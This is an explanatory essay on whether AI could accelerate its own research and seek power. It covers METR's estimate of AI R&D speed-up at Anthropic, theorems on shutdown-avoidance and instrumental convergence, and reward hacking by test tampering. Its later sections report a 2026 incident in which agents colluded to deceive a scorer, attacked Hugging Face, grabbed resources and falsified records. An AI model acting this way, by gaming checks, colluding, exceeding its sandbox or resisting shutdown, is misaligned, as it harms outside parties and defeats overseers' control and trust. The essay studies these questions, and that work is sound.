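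Companies can also buy more chips. Better models earn more money, which pays for more computing, which helps produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues say this economic loop is already running. Power supplies, factories and investors' willingness to pay limit it, so it would probably be slower than a loop in software alone. It could still keep progress accelerating after a software loop had stalled.

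### Data and lopsided progress

Data is less of an obstacle in AI research than in most fields, because an agent can change a training method, run it and measure whether the resulting model scores better. Some researchers argue, however, that most of the progress credited to better algorithms actually comes from better data. Some of those gains, such as those from removing poor text from the training material, can be made only once. AI could keep producing new practice problems for reinforcement learning, though people are still working out how to make good ones.

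Easily measured results could also make progress lopsided. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow technical abilities that help to improve algorithms. AI might therefore improve faster and faster at optimising code and scoring well on tests, while its ability to run a business improves at the ordinary pace.

A narrow acceleration would be much less useful for a takeover, but it might not stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system working only to raise test scores could discover, for example, how to build models that learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use, which would help with almost every task.

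Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* expects neither kind of acceleration. It predicts that AI will become reliable at many tasks it once rarely managed, but not intelligent enough to transform whole fields. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 are hard to reconcile with the second prediction, though mathematics may be an exception because computers can check proofs.

### Tasks that resist automation

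If people still have to do a tenth of the work in AI research, research can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. The limit rises only if AI takes over more of the remaining work. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Tom Davidson and others in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research can overcome such bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be automated last.

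Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, turns this into a second condition for acceleration. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people slow the research. A company that improves only capability spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

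Tadepalli gives each condition its own r, and both values must exceed 1. For efficiency, he divides the annual growth of software efficiency (0.92 on a logarithmic scale) by the growth of research staff (0.86) and gets 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons and gets 3.45. He assumes that a model can do all research tasks shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, and he estimates how work is spread over tasks of different lengths. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do.

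He then repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor and come from the past. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. Learning how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else in the calculation.

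Capability may not be the smaller problem. The task lengths come from METR's own test, and models do considerably worse on real research than on tidy tasks of the same length. A short decision about which experiment to run may also be harder to automate than a long programming job. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so an explosion could fail for reasons it doesn't cover.

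### Slow training runs

A large training run can take three months or more, even with very capable researchers. If every new generation of AI needed a three-month run, each would have to bring two and a half years' worth of improvement at today's pace for progress to be ten times faster. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving one model with shorter rounds of further training. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* adds that better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient in the past, so training runs could get shorter. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how much either approach can help.

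Ord's paper centres its mathematics on this delay, the time for one trip around the loop, which he calls the generation time. He retells an old thought experiment in which computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers do the work that makes the next doubling possible. After the first doubling, the researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

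The infinity appears only because the generation time shrinks towards zero. If each trip around the loop takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and capability stays finite however much each trip adds. The equation with λ and β leaves out this limit because it treats improvement as continuous, as if every gain fed back into research immediately. Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely, because the quickest loops, such as an agent redesigning its own harness, change only a small part of what makes a system good at research.

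Ord finds it plausible that AI progress would first grow at the rate human researchers can sustain, then grow faster as AI takes over their work and each cycle of improvement gets shorter. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth would settle at a steady but very high rate, and later level off as the software approaches its limits. This growth would never come near infinity, but it could still compress years of progress into months. How many years would depend on the length of the shortest possible cycle, which nobody has measured.

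### Chollet's and Thorstad's objections

François Chollet rejected this idea in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that no human has ever designed a mind greater than their own, and that only civilisation as a whole, with its shared tools, could do so. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. Yet scientific progress has been roughly steady, even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

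Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, uses the game of Go to answer the point about civilisation. People developed their skill at Go over many generations, and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a successor to the program that beat Lee Sedol, surpassed them after days of playing against itself. This shows that a machine can sometimes replace centuries of shared learning. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it resembles the easily checked parts of AI research much more than the rest.

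A better reply is that the loop doesn't depend on a single mind, because millions of AI researchers who share results and use every existing tool would be something like a civilisation themselves. Chollet's point about science is stronger, because it suggests that ideas quickly get harder to find. But a gain in software efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, which has no equivalent in a field like physics, so we can't infer from the history of science that an AI loop would be equally steady. The loop's pace depends on whether the extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which r measures.

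In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters haven't given enough evidence for it. He points to bottlenecks, physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. He also argues that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest improvements in performance, for example in chess.

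The growth models now include diminishing returns, and the people who use them accept that physical limits exist. The argument from chess is less secure because it depends on the scale used to measure progress. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on Elo, the usual rating scale. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence, so neither supporters nor critics of an intelligence explosion can simply choose the one that suits them.

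Thorstad can fairly demand strong evidence from anyone who confidently predicts an explosion, because the published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1 and leave out several possible bottlenecks. But the same estimates make it hard to justify giving an explosion only a tiny probability.

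## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Published estimates of r rely on counts of papers and rough figures for staff and spending, because AI companies reveal little about how their research is going. But Anthropic let staff of METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon chart, work inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up its progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

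### What METR examined

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people work on the assessment for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude models for free, mostly for analysing data.

Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a summary of the data METR saw. The data included test scores for unreleased models, the amount of computing used for training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and records of which employees had contributed to which advances. METR also saw internal measurements of how much more efficient training had become. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

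Unreleased models made a large difference to estimates of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up. Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 had estimated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before, and METR's estimate is higher because it includes these models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express reports that three of them finished training between July and October. Zvi notes that with only the public models, someone could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept to its old pace. In the spring, Anthropic had placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier models, or about five months of progress at the old rate. The newer internal models don't fit the single-jump explanation.

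### Comparing the rates before and after October 2025

METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, which amounts to about two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

| Comparison | Recent rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
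| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The overall judgement is the view of most of the METR staff on the project after weighing all the evidence, including what they could not publish. It is not a statistical result, and METR says the team still had considerable uncertainty and some disagreement.

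METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may have understated how fast its models were improving, in which case the change since October 2025 is smaller than it looks. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case their scores are a poor guide and Anthropic's models give the better estimate. The published evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

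The index also favours well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to check. AI has improved most on these tasks, so a doubled rate of progress on the index doesn't mean that models are getting better at judgement or long-term planning twice as fast. METR says it might also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates appear to have risen again recently and gains on the index have sometimes understated the practical effect of a new model.

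Even with these doubts, the assessment is better evidence than anything before it. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration. That was reasonable, because diminishing returns would normally slow progress unless the company greatly increased what it put into research.

### How much of the increase is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in model improvement at Anthropic, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. A company could also improve its models faster by increasing the computing power it uses for training at a faster rate, but METR is confident that this does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic.

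The 80% is AI's share of the increase in the speed of progress. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 divided by 1.2). If progress were instead 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before, AI's effect would be a speedup of about 1.2 or 2.1 times, respectively. These figures leave out whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025, so its full effect on research should be somewhat larger.

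AI's contribution to faster progress is hard to isolate because new methods can also speed it up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several curves on four measures of AI ability, checking how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. People could have invented these models without help from AI, and the scores would still have risen sharply.

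Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A researcher who can prepare ten experiments in the time one used to take may still have to wait for the same chips to run them.

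METR (2026) had raised similar objections in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It criticised the report's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, but that doesn't make people better at estimating how much the tools help.

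Employees told METR in interviews that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people and that AI made few contributions entirely by itself, though METR saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR's view as being that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, but that the pace could by default increase further.

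### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had done so. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster.

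His second reason is serious, since wider use of the same methods would leave everyone less time to deal with the risks. But the company that decided what to remove also benefits from secrecy, and was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. As METR says, readers have to trust the company's judgement more than they should on a question this important. Zvi takes the redactions as a hint that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together.

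The redactions matter most for METR's finding about bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence that a lack of new algorithms, data, or computing for training and experiments would be a significant obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but Anthropic removed the analysis. That analysis would be very useful because economists who doubt an intelligence explosion often expect computing for experiments to be the obstacle. METR also changed its mind about the various bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and is not confident in its view.

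Even without bottlenecks, progress might not keep speeding up. A company could improve its models at twice the old rate for years without speeding up any further, and Cunningham and colleagues estimated in July that the feedback from AI progress to AI research was still too weak for acceleration to sustain itself.

### Research that Claude leads, and OpenAI's research intern

AI companies also publish measures of how much of their research AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and a model might overrate a similar model's work.

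The figure is consistent with METR's finding that most of the acceleration comes from assistance. If Claude did 26% of the research without taking up any human time, and nothing else changed, the research would take people 74% as long. That would make it about 1.35 times as fast, well short of double. The rest of the speed-up would have to come from help with work that people still lead. This comparison is rough, because Claude may also lead projects that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

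Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Six months of rapid growth is weak evidence for this forecast. A company will probably hand the easiest work to AI first, so the last quarter of the work could take much longer to automate than the first.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. The results show less independence than the name suggests. Help Net Security reported that month, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had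 still needed human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028.

An intern of this kind could still save researchers a lot of time. But research also involves choosing the problem and noticing when an approach has failed, and agents did badly at noticing failure when Kirgis and colleagues gave them whole projects.

### Why 80% of the code is not 80% of the progress

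Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026. That figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the company's progress, because writing code is only part of research. People also have to choose a question, design an experiment, wait for the result and decide what it means. Lines of code also differ greatly in importance. Changing one line of a training method may matter more than writing thousands of lines that chart the results.

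Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her time writing code and AI takes over 80% of that work. Even if checking the AI's code takes no time, her work still takes 68% as long as before, so she works about 1.5 times as fast. If AI wrote all the code, she would work about 1.7 times as fast.

This calculation assumes that she keeps doing the same mix of work. But when code takes less effort to write, researchers try things that would once have taken too much programming, so the amount of code they produce is also informative. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been steady until 2025, when Claude began to run code itself instead of only suggesting it. Output rose faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer.

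Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses this figure to estimate how much more research each person gets done. He assumes that a line of code is still worth as much as it was before 2025. On that assumption, every economic model he tries implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. A simple formula shows how such an estimate can work:

research output = constant × (code)^s × (other work)^(1−s)

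Here s is the importance of code relative to everything else. If code increases eightfold while other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^s, which is 2 if s is one third and about 1.5 if s is one fifth.

The weak point is the assumption about quality. AI can produce long-winded code, and people may accept code of little value when producing it takes almost no effort. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa also says that others at METR disagree with him and that nobody else has checked his mathematics. Even if he is right about individual researchers, the company may gain less because its researchers share a limited supply of chips.

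### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of more capable models, has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. People dispute whether Anthropic has crossed it, largely because they disagree about whether AI has doubled the pace of progress.

In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version was less definite. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative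 than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to the news report *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. After the review came out, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that on her reading of it and of Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

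In September Anthropic had still not found a sustained twofold acceleration. According to Zvi, the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. This conflicts less with METR's estimate of about two than it seems to, because METR counted acceleration from every cause and had data from newer models. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, its own effect is about 1.7 times, so METR's numbers don't show that AI alone had doubled the pace.

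A threshold of a twofold speedup is hard to apply when reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. If Anthropic waits until it is sure that progress has doubled, it may find out long after it happened. A policy meant to give early warning should take effect when a doubling is plausible, and according to Anthropic's private account, it was plausible in August.

McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". He said it would cover the speed of the company's progress and where it stood relative to the policy, along with new safety and security measures.

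### The case for doubting the acceleration

The writer Ramez Naam made the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September, before METR's report. He argued that if AI were transforming research, its success rate on real research tasks should be rising, but he read OpenAI's figures for those tasks as flat.

OpenAI's later figures weaken this argument because its agents' success rates on such tasks at least doubled between March and October. Those higher rates show that agents are becoming more useful, but not that the company's research as a whole has sped up.

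Naam has also questioned whether Anthropic's progress is unusual compared with other companies'. He converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale to compare its models with those from OpenAI and Google. In a discussion on Benjamin Todd's newsletter, readers noted that Mythos Preview was on trend in this comparison, while on Anthropic's own version of the index, the same underlying scores looked like six months of progress in about two. So whether a model looks like a leap depends partly on which earlier models it is compared with.

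Across all companies, the top score on Epoch's index has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024, and METR's own estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. These results are the best reason to doubt that AI has doubled the pace of the whole field. Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors, or it may have found methods that they lack. But public scores leave out unreleased models, so they could take months to reflect an acceleration inside several companies.

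### What AI researchers expected

Researchers had described much of this pattern before METR began its work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and other organisations, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of a research project, and finally runs whole projects alone. Anthropic's reliance on AI assistance in 2026 fits the earlier stages of that path.

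University researchers were more doubtful about explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. Company researchers see more of the latest systems, but they also work among people who have staked their careers on rapid progress, so the difference doesn't show which group is right.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed, and 25 agreed. They found some people through papers on self-improvement and others through personal recommendations, so the sample isn't representative and probably includes too many people who already took the idea seriously. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for the exact numbers.

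Twenty people gave a clear answer when asked whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them to themselves, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the circumstances. Those who expected secrecy said that a release would help competitors and that chips used to serve customers could not be used for research. Those who expected a release pointed out that companies need revenue and have to impress investors.

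Both pressures have been present since then. Anthropic sells access to Claude, but the three newest models in METR's assessment were available only inside the company. One of the researchers had warned that this kind of internal use is itself a risk, because outsiders have less information. The public learned how much those models changed the estimate only because Anthropic had chosen to give METR access.

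## Why a capable system might seek power

Faster research would make AI systems more capable, but a takeover also requires aims that conflict with ours, and many people doubt that a machine would have any. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have argued that fear of a takeover confuses intelligence with a wish to dominate. Humans have both because evolution favoured those of our ancestors who competed hard for food, mates and status. Computers have no such history, so on this view even a very intelligent system would do the work people gave it and have no interest in ruling anyone.

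This may well be the right account of human ambition, but the argument for expecting AI to seek power doesn't depend on ambition. People who make that argument accept that intelligence and wishes are separate.

### Goals that help with almost any other goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced systems with very different aims would all tend to protect themselves, keep their aims from being changed, improve their own abilities and acquire resources. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts it, not an urge or feeling.

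Nick Bostrom developed the idea in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, as two separate claims. One of them, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Pinker and LeCun would probably agree, and they take it as a reason not to expect a lust for power. Bostrom concludes from the same thesis that a superintelligence need not care about people.

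His other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some instrumental goals help achieve so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even without any fear of death. A system whose goal is to protect a forest has a reason to avoid being retrained to sell timber. Money, computing power and access to other people's machines are useful for nearly any goal.

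The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave the extreme example of a machine that turns the whole planet, people included, into computers in order to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. In November 2026 a version of Claude helped to prove it without doing anything like this. That is mildly reassuring, but it hardly tests Minsky's idea, because instrumental goals matter most when a system cannot reach its main goal with what it already has. In this case a mathematician guided the work, and the computing power that Anthropic supplied was enough.

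*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) states that resources, continued operation and freedom of action could become useful to a system for achieving other goals. Whether they do depends on the system and its constraints, so the argument does not show that every capable AI must seek power or resist people who intervene.

### A theorem about staying switched on

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace intuitions on both sides of the debate about power-seeking AI with mathematics. They mention LeCun and Pinker among those who suspect that the worry comes from imagining machines as people. Their central result is easiest to see in a small decision tree.

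```
Start ──┬── allow shutdown ── Off
        │
        └── stay on ──┬── A
                      ├── B
                      └── C
```

An agent begins at Start and ends up permanently in one of four states: Off, A, B or C. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent acts to maximize its average reward over the long run, so only the number for its final state matters.

Suppose the four numbers are 10, 6, 3 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four final states. In six of these, Off gets the 10, so the best choice is to allow the shutdown. Staying on is best in the other 18, or three quarters, even though none of these reward functions includes a separate reward for survival. If n final states are reachable by staying on and one by allowing the shutdown, the share of assignments that make staying on the best choice is n/(n + 1), which is 90% for nine states and 99%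 for 99.

Turner and colleagues prove a more general version. They start with any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. If one branch of the tree contains a copy of everything in the other, plus something more, then at least as many of the rearranged functions favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. By the same reasoning, a player of the video game Pac-Man does better by avoiding the ghosts under most ways of assigning rewards, because being caught leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of others within reach.

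They also define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by the reward an agent can expect if it acts as well as possible, averaged over many reward functions. If each final state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has been switched off can expect 1/2. An agent that can still choose among A, B and C can expect the largest of three such numbers, which averages 3/4. Staying on therefore gives an agent more power in this sense.

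The proof needs several assumptions:

- The agent always makes the best possible choice, in a world with a finite number of states that it can observe completely.
- It cares about the distant future. An agent that cared only about the very next step would be equally likely to go either way in the tree.
- The result about avoiding shutdown concerns long-run averages, so any temporary cost of staying on counts for nothing.
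- "Most reward functions" is a count of all the rearrangements, and real developers do not pick one at random.

The last assumption limits the conclusion most. Developers try to choose rewards that produce good behaviour, and we can't tell how often they fail from a tendency among all possible rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but suspect that it may be hard to specify a reward that avoids the problem. An agent can also keep its options open without reducing anyone else's, and they say that nobody yet understands formally when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take power away from others.

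The theorem applies even less well to a language model. Training uses rewards to adjust the model's numbers, but the finished model doesn't have to calculate rewards or try to maximise them. It may have learned habits that scored well in training, such as answering politely and stopping when the work is done. A model asked for a letter can also finish before anybody switches it off, in which case the shutdown doesn't interfere with its task.

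Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), drops the assumption that the system chooses perfectly. It covers any decision-making process that is "retargetable", meaning that people can steer it towards different outcomes by changing a setting such as the reward function. An imperfect chess engine can still be retargetable. If power makes many more outcomes possible, most settings will steer the system towards outcomes that require power. Turner applies this to trained models only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on", but whether they do so is disputed.

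### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test Bostrom's claim. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are random. Sia assigns each way the world could turn out a random value, independent of the others. He then asks which choices a rational Sia would probably make.

If Sia has only two options, each is equally likely to be the better one for her, whatever they are. With more options, she is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to choose actions that lead to further choices. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence.

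Gallow shows that the preference for further choices, which resembles Turner's result, can work against survival. In one example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing her. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of the plans she could make begin with playing, because playing leads to more choices. If her desires are random and she picks a plan at the start and keeps to it, she will usually pull the trigger.

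Gallow also distinguishes what is useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his aims, but he won't try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Likewise, if Sia's only wish is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would only delay the delivery. This distinction exposes a gap in Bostrom's reasoning. Turner's shutdown result has the same gap because it relies on long-run averages, which ignore temporary costs.

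He concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence, because a bias can make an action more likely without making it likely.

One good reply to part of this argument is that random desires are stranger than the aims training would plausibly produce. If Sia's values for different worlds are unrelated, she might love a world with a million houses and hate the same world with one more. Training a system to build houses, earn money or win games is more likely to produce an aim for which more is usually better, and resources help with aims like that. Gallow grants that a system trained for a task would more probably want to do that task than have some arbitrary desire, but he sets the point aside. It can support either side, because the trained aim might be harmless or might be the kind that makes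 resources valuable.

Extinction also requires more than domination does. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. An AI might likewise want some power but not enough to wipe out humanity. This is a stronger reason to doubt extinction than to doubt domination, since states that spare their rivals sometimes rule them.

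Other philosophers think the argument does not yet support any such conclusion. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for AI disempowering humanity rests on a strong version of the convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes a strong enough version. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's argument relies on an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal, which he does not supply. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Goal preservation is the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible.

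These criticisms show that power-seeking doesn't follow from intelligence alone, but not that it is rare in the systems companies build. As Gallow says, finding out how common it is requires empirical work on the desires of real systems, if they have any.

### How training can produce unintended aims

Developers usually want something they cannot measure directly, such as software that works well, so they reward something close to it that a computer can check, such as passing a set of tests. The two agree in most attempts, but when they differ, training reinforces whatever scores well on the check, even if it isn't what the developers wanted.

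Training can quickly make a rare form of cheating common. Suppose a programming agent tampers with the tests in 1% of its attempts and works honestly in the rest. Tampering gets full marks 90% of the time, compared with 30% for honest work. If each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to its success, the odds of tampering triple every round. After five rounds, the agent tampers in about 71% of its attempts, even though no one intended this and the agent needed no dishonest aim at the start. The effect is stronger if a task is impossible, because only cheating earns a reward.

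Developers can repair the tests, penalise tampering and read the agent's work. These steps help, but developers can penalise only the tampering they detect, so the agent may learn to avoid being caught.

Even a system trained with an accurate reward can learn the wrong aim. In an experiment that Lauro Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the far right. During training, going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward, so the agent had not learned which one mattered.

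Mistakes like these produce unintended aims, but most would be harmless, like running past coins. The danger Omohundro and Bostrom describe arises when a system with such an aim can plan, and when achieving the aim requires something people would rather the system did not have.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents did something close to this. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a piece of test software through a particular flaw and retrieve some data as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards.

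Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The makers of the test had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered other agents, and set up a shared message board. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

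The agents had a general way to produce the right answers within hours. But they believed an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they organised large joint projects to deceive it. The attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined, grew out of this work. The investigators think the agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked more than they wanted to steal the answers. OpenAI had not set up the check they were trying to defeat.

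The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help with the cheating and were generally inclined to help other agents. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. A discussion of the investigation on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, mentions one agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious.

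Some of this fits the theory of instrumental goals well. Greenblatt's short summary of the findings (2026) lists access to shared equipment and passwords among the agents' reasons for joining. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra said the agents often sought things that might be useful later, such as better internet access, without a specific plan for using them. None of this was part of their assigned tasks.

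However, some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, so that the rest could learn from the result. An instinct for survival would not produce this behaviour, but it is consistent with Omohundro's argument. On his account, staying on is valuable only as a means to an agent's goals, so an agent that expects to fail anyway has little to protect. The agents' willingness to help strangers with their tasks is harder to explain, since it did not improve their own scores. It may be a habit from training, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

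The agents also tried to falsify records of what they had done, and about 7% of the records the investigators examined contained small false entries. Whenever the agents explained why they wanted to tamper with the records, they said it was to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, though the tampering may look like an attempt to escape human supervision.

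These findings come from six days of work at OpenAI, a sample of about 1,300 agent records, and analysis done largely by AI systems that the investigators describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from omissions marked in the text. They did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out part of what led it to act.

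### Other cases from 2026

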